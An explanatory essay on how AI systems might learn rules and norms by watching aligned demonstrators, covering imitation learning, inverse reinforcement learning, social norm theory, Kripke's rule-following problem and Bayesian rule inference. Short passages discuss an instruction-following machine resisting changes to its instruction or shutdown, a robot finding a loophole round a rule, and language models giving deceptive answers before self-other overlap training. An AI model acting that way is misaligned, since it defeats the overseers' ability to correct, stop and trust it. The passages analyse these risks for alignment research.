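# Learning to follow rules by watching aligned agents in varied situations

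## Rules, commands and learning by watching

An agent learns a rule by watching when it sees others act as the rule requires and starts to do the same, without being told the rule. People learn much of everyday conduct this way, such as how a queue forms, which chair in the staff room belongs to somebody, and what "tidy up before you go" means in a particular kitchen. This kind of learning is a research problem in artificial intelligence because engineers want machines that can enter a hospital or an office and fit in, and nobody can list in advance everything that is expected there. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care home, where a new member of staff has to work out on the first day where to walk without disrupting residents, when the television channel may change and how people line up for snacks. Like the new staff member, a care robot would have to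 work these things out from what other people do and how they react.

### The set-up

The learner is called the observer, or the newcomer when it enters a community that already has rules. The agents it watches are called demonstrators. The observer receives a set of records, each containing a command, a context and what a demonstrator then did. The context includes the place, the objects in it, the people present and the task. The command is blank when the rule is unstated. The observer must later act correctly in contexts that appear in none of the records.

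Suppose the observer is a service robot that watches several people in three places, and in each place a supervisor tells them, "Clear the table." In the canteen, they carry trays and plates to the return rack and wipe the surface, but leave the salt and the water jug. In the laboratory, they cap the reagent bottles and lock them in a cabinet, put used glassware by the sink, and do not touch a flask on a running stirrer. In the library, they put the books on a returns trolley, never back on the shelves, and leave an absent reader's open notebook. Then somebody in a repair workshop gives the robot the same order for a table holding three empty coffee cups and a half-assembled radio. The robot should take the cups and leave the radio. An observer that had learnt "remove everything" would take the radio too, and one that had learnt "carry things to the rack" would be stuck because the workshop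 has no rack.

All of this assumes that the demonstrators are aligned agents, meaning that they do what the command or norm actually requires. A robot that copies someone who clears a table by sweeping everything into a bin has learnt the wrong thing. The observer's designers therefore have to check that the demonstrators are aligned.

### Policies and how an observer gets one

The observer ultimately needs a policy, which maps situations, and commands where there are any, to actions. π(a | s, c, g) is the probability of action a given the momentary state s, the context c and the command g. In the canteen, a good policy gives a high probability to walking towards the rack when the robot has a plate in its gripper and the command is "Clear the table."

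Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions of demonstrators. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, speak of the demonstrators collectively as "the expert", and the word deserves some caution, because a person can be expert at a task and careless about the rules around it. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the training program goes through N recorded steps and adjusts the policy to make this loss small:

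L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ, cᵢ, gᵢ)

Each step contributes minus the log probability that the observer's policy gives to the action the demonstrator took. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum (with natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, derive this loss, for policies that depend on the state alone, from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence is the log probability under the demonstrator's policy minus the log probability under the observer's, averaged over what the demonstrator does. Training cannot change the first term, so it can bring the two policies together only by raising the probability the observer's policy gives to the recorded actions.

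The loss covers only states that some demonstrator reached. If the robot drops a cup and no demonstrator ever did, the policy has no training data for that situation, and its next action may take the robot further from the recorded states. Burnwal and colleagues call cloned policies very fragile for this reason.

Behaviour cloning also requires data on the demonstrator's actions. A camera in the canteen records where the plate is at each moment, but not the forces in the demonstrator's arm. In learning from observation, the observer gets only the sequence of states, without action labels, and has to find its own actions that produce a similar sequence. An inverse dynamics model can help by predicting, from two successive states, the action that leads from one to the other. Burnwal and colleagues note that people ordinarily imitate without action labels. The method also suits an observer whose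 body differs from the demonstrator's. For example, a slow robot can still get the plates to the rack even though it cannot match a fast robot's movements.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that some tasks require the robot to match the demonstrator's exact path and others only the end result, a distinction the loss above doesn't make. In the canteen, the route to the rack doesn't matter, but in the laboratory the robot should copy a demonstrator who keeps an acid bottle upright all the way.

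Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from the demonstrators' behaviour to a reward function that would make it sensible. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy that collects the most reward. Once the observer has inferred a reward function, it can plan for itself. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe imitation as learning "how" the expert solves the task and IRL as learning "why" the expert behaves that way. Knowing why is useful when the surroundings change and the old movements no longer work.

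Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Less trivially, a reward for empty tables, one for full racks and one for a contented supervisor all predict the same walk across the canteen, but they predict different behaviour in the workshop. The standard remedy, the maximum entropy method, picks the most random policy consistent with the demonstrations. This determines which policy to attribute to the demonstrators, but not which reward function underlies it.

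### What people do and what they expect of each other

Much of what the demonstrators do in the example is not part of the command. The library supervisor never mentions the trolley, but the staff use it because the library has a norm about who may reshelve books.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, something in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it (prevalence) and demand that others follow it (normative demand). Normative demand often leads to sanctions, which are visible negative responses to a violation. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition because a community might uphold a norm without needing them.

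Context is part of a norm, which is one way norms differ from values such as fairness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* gives the example of hitting someone, which may be fine in a boxing match but not in daily life. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. This figure comes from early work, and the question probably raised it somewhat, because people asked to name rules for a jogging path will think of rules about jogging. Still, it suggests that an observer could apply few of the norms learned in the canteen unchanged in the laboratory.

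Norms also come in degrees. One notation that Malle and colleagues discuss gives each pair of action and context a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. In the library, reshelving a book would be near 0, using the trolley near 1, and carrying two books at a time around 0.5. The same proposal represents prevalence as a confidence interval around that value. This is convenient, but it can make a demand look uncertain just because few people comply with it. Malle and colleagues stress that people sometimes keep demanding behavior that few of them still practice.

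An observer mostly sees how common a behaviour is, but a common behaviour is not necessarily a norm. Malle and colleagues remark that many people put milk in their coffee but nobody demands that others do so, whereas people do demand that others stand in line to order. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew the same distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961), between a group that regularly goes to the cinema on Saturday nights and a group whose men regularly bare their heads in church. In the second group, members criticise a man who keeps his hat on, they generally accept that his lapse is a good reason for the criticism, and at least some of them regard the practice as a standard for everybody. Hart called this last feature the internal aspect of rules. He denied that it was a matter of feelings, since people can accept a rule without feeling compelled to follow it. It is an attitude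 expressed in criticism, in demands, and in the admission that the demands are justified, all of which a bystander could in principle hear.

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990), a social psychology study of littering, separates descriptive norms, what most people do, from injunctive norms, what most people approve or disapprove of. It stresses that the two can conflict. In a park where most visitors drop their wrappers and most disapprove of littering, an observer that copies the majority will break the rule. Malle and colleagues' definition would class a merely descriptive norm as a widespread habit.

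People can also be wrong about their own community. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people comply with a norm because they believe that enough others conform in situations of this type and that enough others expect them to conform. Either belief can be false. The encyclopedia cites a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would be. It also cites an ethnographic account of starving hunters who hunted alone to avoid having to share their prey. Someone filming them would have recorded no sharing, even though the norm of sharing explained why they hunted alone.

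Critics of Hart have argued that a practice need not be a rule, even if people would defend it. Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, reports their example of people standing back from the kerb before they cross a busy road, which they have good reason to do although no rule requires it. Keeping one's sleeve out of a flame is a laboratory equivalent. The critics also argued that a duty can exist without a practice, as when a vegetarian in a society of meat-eaters says that killing animals for food is wrong. Adams replies that Hart never meant to give necessary and sufficient conditions for a rule, only to distinguish following one from merely behaving alike. Both objections matter for an observer, because criticism is strong evidence of a rule but not proof, and an observer that learns a community's norms perfectly has learnt what its members hold each other to, which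 may or may not be right.

### A command from one speaker

A norm needs a community behind it, whereas a command needs one person with authority and someone to hear it. In an earlier chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart starts with a gunman who orders a bank clerk to hand over the money. The order "dies with the occasion" because once the clerk has complied, there is nothing left to obey. A law stands until someone withdraws it, and it is general, covering a type of conduct and a class of persons. Hart reserves "command" for cases where the speaker appeals to respect for authority, which the gunman cannot do.

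"Clear the table" is a command in this sense. The supervisor has the standing to give it, it concerns this table, and the people within earshot have carried it out once the table is clear. The trolley rule will still apply tomorrow to whoever handles the books, without anyone repeating it. Some cases fall in between, such as "Clear the tables at two every day", which comes from one speaker but continues to apply after the day it is given.

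Ordering someone to do something also means addressing that person. Hart observes that the gunman would be ordering nobody if he spoke in an empty room. The robot in the example overhears commands meant for other people. It can learn from them what someone given such a command is supposed to do, but nobody has yet told the robot to do anything.

Following an instruction means doing what one is told, as the speaker means it, because one was told. An onlooker has difficulty telling whether the instruction was the reason for the act. Hart asked what makes an act count as obedience when the person would certainly have done the same without an order. For example, diners in many canteens return their trays unprompted. If the supervisor happens to tell them to do so just before they get up, a robot watching them sees a command followed by compliance, even though the command may have made no difference.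 The behaviour it sees therefore combines the speaker's wishes with the standing norms of the place.

### Where the idea comes from

This kind of learning came from several fields. Roboticists took the idea of imitation from psychology and used it to avoid writing reward functions by hand. Cognitive scientists came to it by studying people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* treats norms as group rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and surveys research on how children acquire them and why people punish violations. Researchers on multi-agent systems, software in which many programs interact, arrived at much the same problem. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) asks how to identify a society's norms by observing it, and how to tell an individual's norms from the society's.

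Alignment theory studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In this field, Demski's agenda *Learning Normativity* treats norms as the outcome of a complex negotiation between people. On this view, what people do contains a lot of information about norms but does not settle them.

Malle and colleagues concluded that observation alone would not produce a norm-competent agent, partly because an onlooker usually sees nothing when people respect a prohibition. They proposed building in a starting set of norms that the machine then updates. They also objected that most learning methods of the time produced behaviour without stating the rule behind it. Language models can now state a rule, and in tests by Li and colleagues the newcomer writes down its current guess as it goes along. The guess may be wrong, which raises the question of how an observer gets from records like those of the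 canteen to the meaning of a command, a shared norm or a prohibition. The last question is what the result depends on, above all which contexts the observer sees and whether the people it watches are worth copying.

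## How learning a rule differs from learning values or empathy

Three robots could watch the same canteen staff carry trays to the rack and each learn something different. The first learns what to do when a supervisor orders it to clear a table. The second works out what the staff are trying to achieve. The third comes to want the staff to get what they want. On an ordinary day, a visitor could not tell the robots apart because all three would carry trays to the rack.

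### One record, three lessons

Take the library record, in which a librarian moves the books to the trolley and leaves the absent reader's notebook alone.

The rule learner stores a conditional policy: when someone with the authority to give command g does so in context c, do A. In this example, A is "put the books on the trolley and leave people's belongings." The policy doesn't include the reason the books go there.

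The value learner uses IRL to infer a reward function from the librarian's behaviour, for example

R = 3 · (table free) + 2 · (books on trolley) + 5 · (belongings undisturbed)

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. The numbers are invented. Once the observer has settled on R, it adopts R as its own objective and plans accordingly. The command then matters only as evidence about R.

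The empathic learner has an objective of its own and adds other people's rewards to it:

U = R_self + Σ λⱼ Rⱼ

The weight λⱼ determines how much person j counts. Zero means indifference, 1 means the robot counts j's reward as much as its own, and a negative weight means spite. Suppose fetching the trolley lowers the robot's reward by 2, through time and battery use, and raises the librarian's by 3, by saving a walk. With λ = 0.5 the robot's total is −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so it doesn't fetch the trolley. With λ = 1 the total is +1, so it does. The rule learner fetches the trolley either way. People presumably have to learn such weights too. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how they learn to trade off the interests of different individuals in their own groups and in the wider society.

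An empathic learner needs an estimate of each Rⱼ, so it contains a value learner, but the two use the estimate differently. A value learner that watches the librarian fetch herself a coffee and adopts her whole reward function will want coffee itself, whereas an empathic learner will want her to have coffee. In everyday speech, empathy also means feeling what somebody else feels, but the formula doesn't require that.

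### Where the three part

Suppose the supervisor now says, "Lay the table." The rule learner has no record of this command, so it has to ask or extrapolate from the words. A value learner whose reward function contains "table free" has a reason to remove any plates people put on the table, unless it has also inferred that the staff care about doing what the supervisor asks. The empathic learner sees that the supervisor wants plates on the table and puts them there, unless someone with a larger weight prefers the table bare.

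Obeying a rule sometimes hurts someone. For example, an inhaler may be lying among the dirty plates in a canteen while its owner coughs in the corridor. If the records contain nothing similar, the rule learner may carry the inhaler off to the rack. The value learner may do the same, because the canteen staff never had to choose between tidying a table and helping someone breathe, so their behaviour doesn't show which they would choose. The empathic learner can take the inhaler to its owner without ever having seen anyone do this, but it is harder to direct. If it knows that a visitor is hungry but not that the leftovers have gone off, it might give the visitor food that the manager has ordered it to throw away.

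When nobody gives a command, a robot that has learnt only to carry out commands does nothing. It should still follow norms that apply without a command, such as keeping the doorway clear. A value learner that sees dirty tables starts cleaning them, and may also clean tables in the building next door. An empathic learner looks for someone to help, whether or not that person wants help.

The last case concerns taste. The canteen staff like sorting trays by colour, while the owner of the workshop just wants the coffee cups gone. A value learner that attributes a love of sorting to the staff comes to love sorting too, so it sorts the owner's cups. The empathic learner has no reason to sort, since the staff are not there to enjoy it. The rule learner avoids sorting the cups only if it has left sorting out of the rule, and plain imitation gives it no reason to do that. It needs a way to separate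 what the order required from what the staff happened to like. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) propose assuming that norms are shared and desires are individual.

### The case for rules

The case for teaching machines norms starts with preventing harm. A laboratory robot that doesn't know to keep acid out of the sink is dangerous, while not knowing the quickest way to clear a bench only makes it a nuisance. Engineers will keep improving what machines can do anyway, so on this argument the neglected problem is teaching machines what they must not do, which is what most norms cover. A machine that followed norms could be useful and fairly harmless before anyone had settled what humanity values, and people would still make the larger decisions. Some norms, however, require action, such as helping an injured stranger.

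Norms also permit many ways of doing the same task. There are dozens of ways to clear the canteen table without breaking a rule, and it makes little sense to ask which of them complies most. A reward function, by contrast, ranks them all, and a strong optimiser will look for the highest-ranked option, even if the designers never thought of it.

A group's norms already combine its members' wishes into rules, so a newcomer can learn the rules directly instead of working them out from those wishes. An observer who knew only that every driver wants to arrive alive would not know whether to drive on the left or the right. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the same point about human societies in general. Societies get people to behave well by agreeing, through informal and formal processes, on which behaviours are acceptable, rather than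 by giving everyone the same preferences. People then adjust their conduct to fit. Contracts depend on this background. For example, everybody expects a cleaner not to break the vases, even though nobody mentions it.

Norms also look easier to learn than a complete set of human values. People find it hard to say what they value, and may not know, but most pick up the customs of a new workplace within weeks. Researchers can check whether a machine follows a known custom, but nobody has a list of correct values to check it against. This does not show that learning norms is easier than every alternative, such as building a machine that lets people correct it.

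In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that preferences do not capture the full content of human values, and that a single utility function cannot represent values that people are unable to weigh against each other. They would rather align an AI system with normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. On this view, a library robot's duties, like a librarian's, would not come from adding up what all the readers want.

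Demski also distinguishes norms from values, but he is more cautious about how an observer could learn them. His main example is language. A child hears speech full of slips and still learns to tell correct usage from mistakes. Native speakers recognise errors more reliably than they avoid them, and they cannot state most of the grammar they follow. The child has no gold standard, meaning no source of information it could treat as the truth, because demonstrations contain errors, teachers make mistakes, and explicit rules have exceptions. Demski wants a learner that can later decide that some of its feedback was wrong, or that a whole type of feedback is unreliable, for instance because a supervisor gives worse answers just before lunch. A companion piece, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, also gives a reason for not fixing the loss function in advance, which is that a formula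 defines exactly what is good when its designers meant only to point roughly in the right direction.

Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with two colleagues, doubts that language has a single correct usage to converge on. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and each group is right by its own standards. He also notes that if no feedback is trustworthy, feedback about feedback isn't either. He finds none of Demski's suggestions for stopping this regress satisfying, though he adds that a research agenda need not have solved its own problems. The first criticism matters little for an observer of norms, because norms vary with context anyway. The regress is more serious, because the observer has to take something for granted at some point.

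Instruction-following is a narrower target. Its advocates want a machine whose main aim is to follow the instructions of its principals, the people in charge of it, as they intend them, and to check with them when in doubt. They compare it to a good employee, who wouldn't carry out an instruction to increase sales of one product by ruining sales of another. The employee also wouldn't clear the boss's calendar without asking, even when quite sure that the boss needs a holiday. Designers would not have to write down human values before switching the machine on. They could correct mistakes as they appeared, and "stop" would be another instruction for the machine to follow. The machine could also help with its own correction by answering questions about what it intends to do. The advocates admit that all this works better if machines become more capable gradually, because people then have time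 to ask those questions.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that following a rule "as the speaker means it" still requires learning values. In the workshop, the words "Clear the table" do not determine whether the radio should go. The robot has to know that the owner is in the middle of repairing it and would be upset to find it in a box. Rules read literally can also do harm. A robot that may never enter a home uninvited will wait outside a burning flat while someone inside needs help. Critics conclude that everything good about following norms comes from understanding their purpose, and that learning this purpose is value learning.

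The reply is that the robot needs to know far less. To leave the radio alone, it has to know what this owner wants done with this table, but not how the owner ranks friendship against money or what a good future would look like. Where it is unsure, it can ask. This seems right for clearing tables, but it is less convincing for an order such as "Make the hospital run better," where the speaker's meaning includes most of what people care about in hospitals. The robot still has less to learn, but the difference shrinks as commands become broader.

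Another objection is that clever agents find ways round fixed rules. A tidying robot that is forbidden to use the bin may push the rubbish under a cupboard instead. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy, the plan closest to the forbidden one that no rule excludes. The problem arises when rules constrain an agent that is maximising something else. A robot that has only learnt to act as the staff do has no separate goal that would lead it to get round the rules. Many useful systems will have goals, however, and the usual reply is that their rules must be updated, just as communities make new rules when somebody finds a loophole.

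Communities are slow to change their norms, which tend to assume the abilities of the people who live under them. For example, a community might let everyone say what they like and encourage them to be interesting. This is harmless among people because people can only be so interesting. A machine that could make its talk irresistible would break no rule but might still do great damage. Norms also differ between places and generations within a large group, so an observer has to know whose norms it is learning and keep watching after it has learnt them. Doing nothing when in doubt is not always safe either, because a robot that stops in a doorway blocks the way out.

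In *Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro argues that a system governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe. Deontology is the family of moral theories that judge acts by duties and prohibitions instead of by outcomes alone, and it seems suited to safe machines because it forbids harming people. D'Alessandro argues that moral behaviour and safe behaviour can differ, and that designers should choose safety when the two conflict. His argument concerns machines that treat moral principles as binding and reason from them. A robot that picks up the customs of a canteen is doing something more modest, with the advantage that generations of diners have already tried those customs. The argument applies more strongly if the robot generalises from the customs to a principle and then uses that principle where no community ever has.

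Advocates of instruction-following have themselves listed many of its other problems. A machine whose main goal is to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to stop anybody from changing that instruction, because a change would leave the job unfinished. Designers could give the next instruction more weight than the current one, but then the machine would have a reason to stop anybody from switching it off before the next instruction arrives. Some advocates suggest that designers could then rank shutdown first, openness to new instructions second and the current task third, though even they find this ranking clumsy.

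The machine also has to know whose instructions count. Its principals may disagree, die or be impersonated, and a machine that follows instructions better can also do more for a stranger who gets around its safeguards. The principals may also be foolish or malicious. In practice, developers train language models to follow instructions, refuse harmful ones and solve hard problems, all at once. If a system remembers its own conclusions about how to reconcile these aims, it may end up with priorities that nobody chose. Some of the people who compiled the list still expect instruction-following to be easier than aligning a machine with human values, and more likely to be tried.

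### Why behaviour does not fix values

Value learning has a difficulty of its own, which no amount of watching removes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p turns wants into conduct, and it includes every bias and bad habit. The policy is what comes out:

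p(R) = π

An observer sees an agent's behaviour, which is evidence about its policy π, and wants to recover its reward function R. But for every π and R there is a planner that maps R to π, such as the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

Four different explanations predict every movement of the canteen worker who carries plates to the rack. She may want the plates there and act sensibly. She may want nothing and carry plates automatically, which corresponds to a reward of zero and a planner that ignores rewards. She may get 1 unit of reward for each particular movement she makes and have no further aim. Or she may detest full racks and plan so perversely that she always does what she likes least.

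This is worse than the familiar ambiguity of IRL. If demonstrators are perfectly rational, an observer can in principle remove most of the ambiguity by watching them in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so further observation can't help, yet the observer still can't determine the reward function. In practice, a machine that acts under this ambiguity can have high regret, which is the gap between the reward a policy collects and the most any policy could have collected. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

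When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that this preference does not help. Any explanation that reproduces the policy must contain roughly as much information as the policy itself. The degenerate explanations are among the simplest because they contain hardly anything more. A few extra instructions turn a description of the policy into "she wants nothing and does this" or "she is rewarded for doing exactly this." A sensible account is longer because it also has to specify how strong each human bias is. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the sensible account produces another that is about as short, so simplicity cannot distinguish somebody who loves tidy tables from somebody who hates them and always does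 the opposite of what she wants.

Some of this argument is informal. The result about simple explanations holds for "reasonable" programming languages, which have no agreed definition, and the claim that sensible accounts are complicated is a conjecture with supporting reasons. The basic result does not depend on either. People do read each other's wishes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot have learned these from observation alone. IRL programs also rely on normative assumptions, usually that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and this works on many well-specified tasks.

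Rule learning avoids the theorem's problem in one sense. The theorem assumes the policy is already known, and a learner that needs only the policy can stop there, without deciding whether the worker loves or hates full racks. In practice, the learner has only a limited number of records and must extrapolate from the canteen to the workshop, which requires assumptions about which situations are alike. This is the ordinary problem of induction. More varied observation helps with it, but does not help separate what the worker wants from how the worker plans.

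Rule learning avoids this problem less completely if the observer wants to know what the norm requires and not just what people do. If everyone in the canteen leaves the salt on the table, the norm may be to leave it there, or it may be to put it away and the whole staff is lax. Behaviour again depends on two things the observer can't see, the norm and how far people comply with it, and many combinations fit. A reprimand would help, but it is also behaviour that the observer has to interpret. The observer therefore has to assume something, for instance that most people comply with shared norms most of the time, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan do. That is a normative assumption in the sense just described, but it seems safer than a theory of human rationality, because norms that hardly anybody in a community follows tend not to last. The errors are also likely to be smaller, since a rule learner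 that is wrong about the salt still does what the staff do, while a value learner that has the sign of the reward function wrong works against them.

### Altruism in a kitchen game

With suitable assumptions, programs can learn something like a value by watching. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tried this with generosity in *Culturally-attuned AI*. They had 300 adults in the United States play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. The chef on the right had a long walk to the onions, and the chef on the left could help by leaving an onion on a "bridge" between the halves, but lost cooking time by doing so. Each round lasted 60 seconds, and a chef earned 10 points per soup. The players didn't know that the other chef was controlled by a program, which called for help whenever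 its chef passed the bridge empty-handed.

Of the players, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, the team expected the Latino group to share more. In the first round it did, averaging 0.24 onions shared per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for the White group. Sharing varied widely within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21), so the difference between the groups was less than half a standard deviation. Sharing also depended on recent experience. Players whom the program helped in the second round shared about twice as much in the third as in the first, while the others hardly changed.

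The team then used IRL to infer a reward function from each group's play. Both functions assigned a high reward to onions in the player's own pot. The Latino group's function assigned more reward to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding an onion. To compare agents, the team divided each function's average reward for recorded acts of sharing by its average reward for recorded acts of cooking. The agent trained on the Latino group's play had the higher ratio in the original kitchen and, without further training, in six new layouts.

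A harder test replaced onions with money. At each step the agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent, and both had unpredictable expenses. The agent trained on the Latino players donated more often, and the agents tended to give when they had plenty and the other had run out. They appeared to apply a value learned in the soup task to money, but partly because the researchers had specified by hand that "other agent has onion" was an instance of "other agent has the resource." Reward functions do often carry over to new situations better than copied actions do, but Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they made this link themselves and leave learning such general features to future work.

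A rule learner might have learnt "when the other chef calls, put an onion on the bridge," which would not help an agent decide what to do with money. The IRL agents instead learnt a reward for another agent's having things, which resembles the term λⱼRⱼ in the empathy formula. But this reward depends on whether the other chef has an onion, not on whether the chef is better off with it, so the agents might keep handing onions to a chef who already had too many. They did not learn a norm either. Nobody in the game reproached a player for keeping the onions, and the study measured how often people shared, but not whether they expected others to share. The study shows that the method can work, but it is thin evidence about a culture's values because it covered only two groups and one kind of generosity, in a game where helping took little time.

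### Empathy with and without feeling

Some research on empathy in AI changes how language models represent themselves and others internally. A model processes text as patterns of numerical activity, and the pattern for a sentence about the model itself differs from the pattern for a similar sentence about somebody else. Self-other overlap training adjusts the model to bring the two patterns closer together. Researchers hope that a system that represents others much as it represents itself will have less reason to deceive them. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu et al., 2024) reports tests of models in scenarios that gave them a reason to lie. In Mistral 7B, a small model, the share of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% after the training.

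Such a large fall in lying is encouraging, but it does not establish that the models gave any weight to another person's welfare. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, add that the method rests mainly on intuition and depends on finding the right patterns for self and other inside the model. Too much overlap between the two could also cause trouble for a robot that learns norms by watching, since the robot in the library has to clearly distinguish its own things from the absent reader's notebook.

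In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn and colleagues describe the present task as "purely epistemic," meaning that the system only has to find out which things around it are agents and what they are trying to do, and feeling is not involved. Their method is based on simulation theory in psychology, which holds that people understand others by running their own decision-making as if they were in the other's place. Similarly, their system uses an agent that has already learnt one game as a model of agents in general.

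They tested it on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. One agent had learnt to collect food, and its network weights served as the starting point. The system then watched another agent that had learnt to walk to the lower-left edge, alongside a decoy that moved at random. It received no labels for the actions. For each possible action a it estimated how likely the watched agent was to take it and which state s′ would follow, and it added these up into a prediction of the next state:

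p*(s′ | s) = Σ P(a) · q(s′ | s, a)

Training made this prediction match what happened next, penalised the system if its weights moved far from those of the food-collecting agent, and pushed it to commit to definite actions. After 35 episodes of the edge game, the system played far better than a random walker and nearly as well as the agent it had watched. It had to ignore the decoy to do this, because the decoy's steps could not be explained as anyone's choices.

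The skill would be useful to any observer, since a robot in a real canteen must work out which of the moving things are demonstrators. But the skill alone corresponds to λ = 0, because the system can predict what another agent will do and has no stake in whether that agent succeeds. Kuhn and colleagues eventually want to merge the system's policy with those of the agents around it, so that it acts partly on their behalf. They have not yet built this, or tested the method with several real agents at once or with a starting agent that differs much from the one it observes.

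## Why the learner must see the same command in different situations

An observer that can tell which moving things in a canteen are people still has to work out which rule they are following. Any finite record of behaviour fits many rules, so watching for longer doesn't settle the question. If staff have cleared the plates from twenty tables, their behaviour so far fits "remove everything", "remove dishes", "remove whatever is there before three o'clock" and "remove the first five hundred objects and then stop".

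### Plus and quus

Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that any course of action agrees with a rule under some interpretation of it. Saul Kripke turned the remark into an argument in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Imagine somebody who has never added a number as large as 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

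x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus, so according to the sceptic she should now say 5.

Kripke thought the suggestion wild, but found it hard to say what fact about her makes it false. Better evidence wouldn't help, because the sceptic already grants that she remembers everything she ever did or thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* therefore calls the problem metaphysical, since it concerns what it is to mean plus rather than how anyone could know that she meant it.

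The observer in the canteen only needs to know which rule the staff are probably following. It can start from a prior, which gives each candidate rule a probability before the observer sees any records. A prior that favours short, uniform rules gives "remove the first five hundred objects and then stop" almost no weight. Kripke rejected simplicity as an answer to the sceptic because a preference for simple hypotheses doesn't explain what would make one of them true, but a learner can still use that preference. The sceptic's argument therefore doesn't rule out learning a rule from examples, though it does show that examples alone are never enough, because no number of sums below 57 can correct a prior that favours quus.

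Real learners sometimes have such a prior. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) studied language models that had learnt to add numbers up to a certain length. The models were almost always right at those lengths, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers, although the rule for adding them is the same. Six remedies from earlier research in many cases let the models add longer numbers, but accuracy still collapsed beyond a new limit. They add that success on a few longer sums would not have proved that a model had learnt the rule either.

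Kripke's own solution was to look at the community. Other speakers can say that she means plus if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. This suits norms well, because what the library's rule requires for an unforeseen object depends partly on what the librarians would correct. A robot that works among them can receive such corrections, but a model in a benchmark test, as Barman and colleagues point out, is tested only against a fixed list of past judgments.

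### The laptop on the table

Bayes' rule says how records should change the probabilities of the candidate rules. For two rules A and B and a set of records D, it reads:

P(B | D) / P(A | D) = [P(B) / P(A)] · [P(D | B) / P(D | A)]

The first bracket contains the prior odds. The second, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the records are under each rule.

Suppose "Clear the table" could mean A, "remove everything", or B, "remove only dishes", and that demonstrators depart from their rule 5% of the time. When a table holds only dishes, both rules predict a bare table with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 1, so even after twenty such tables the observer knows no more about which rule is right than it did at the start. The next table has a laptop among the plates, and the demonstrator takes the plates and leaves the laptop. This has probability 0.95 under B and 0.05 under A,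 so the odds shift by a factor of 19 towards B.

An observer that began with even odds is now 95% sure of B. An observer that began by thinking A nine times as likely as B is about 68% sure of B, and a second laptop raises its odds to roughly 40 to 1 in favor of B. If the demonstrators are careless and err 20% of the time, each laptop shifts the odds by only a factor of 4. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the same worker leaves the same laptop twice because she is afraid of dropping it, the second occasion adds little evidence, and if the habit is hers alone, the observer can learn that only by watching other demonstrators.

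The laptop rules out "remove everything" but fits several other rules. Here is what four rules predict for three objects that might lie among the plates:

| Rule | Laptop | Used napkin | Diner's cheap notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything | take | take | take |
| Remove only dishes | leave | leave | leave |
| Remove all but valuables | leave | take | take |
| Remove all but people's belongings | leave | take | leave |

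Suppose the learner watches the staff leave a laptop, take a napkin and leave a notebook, each at a different table. If it started by giving each of the four rules a probability of 25%, it should now give the last one about 90%. If it had instead watched the staff leave laptops at three hundred tables, the last three rules would still be tied at a third each. A new scene helps the learner choose between the remaining rules only if they predict different actions.

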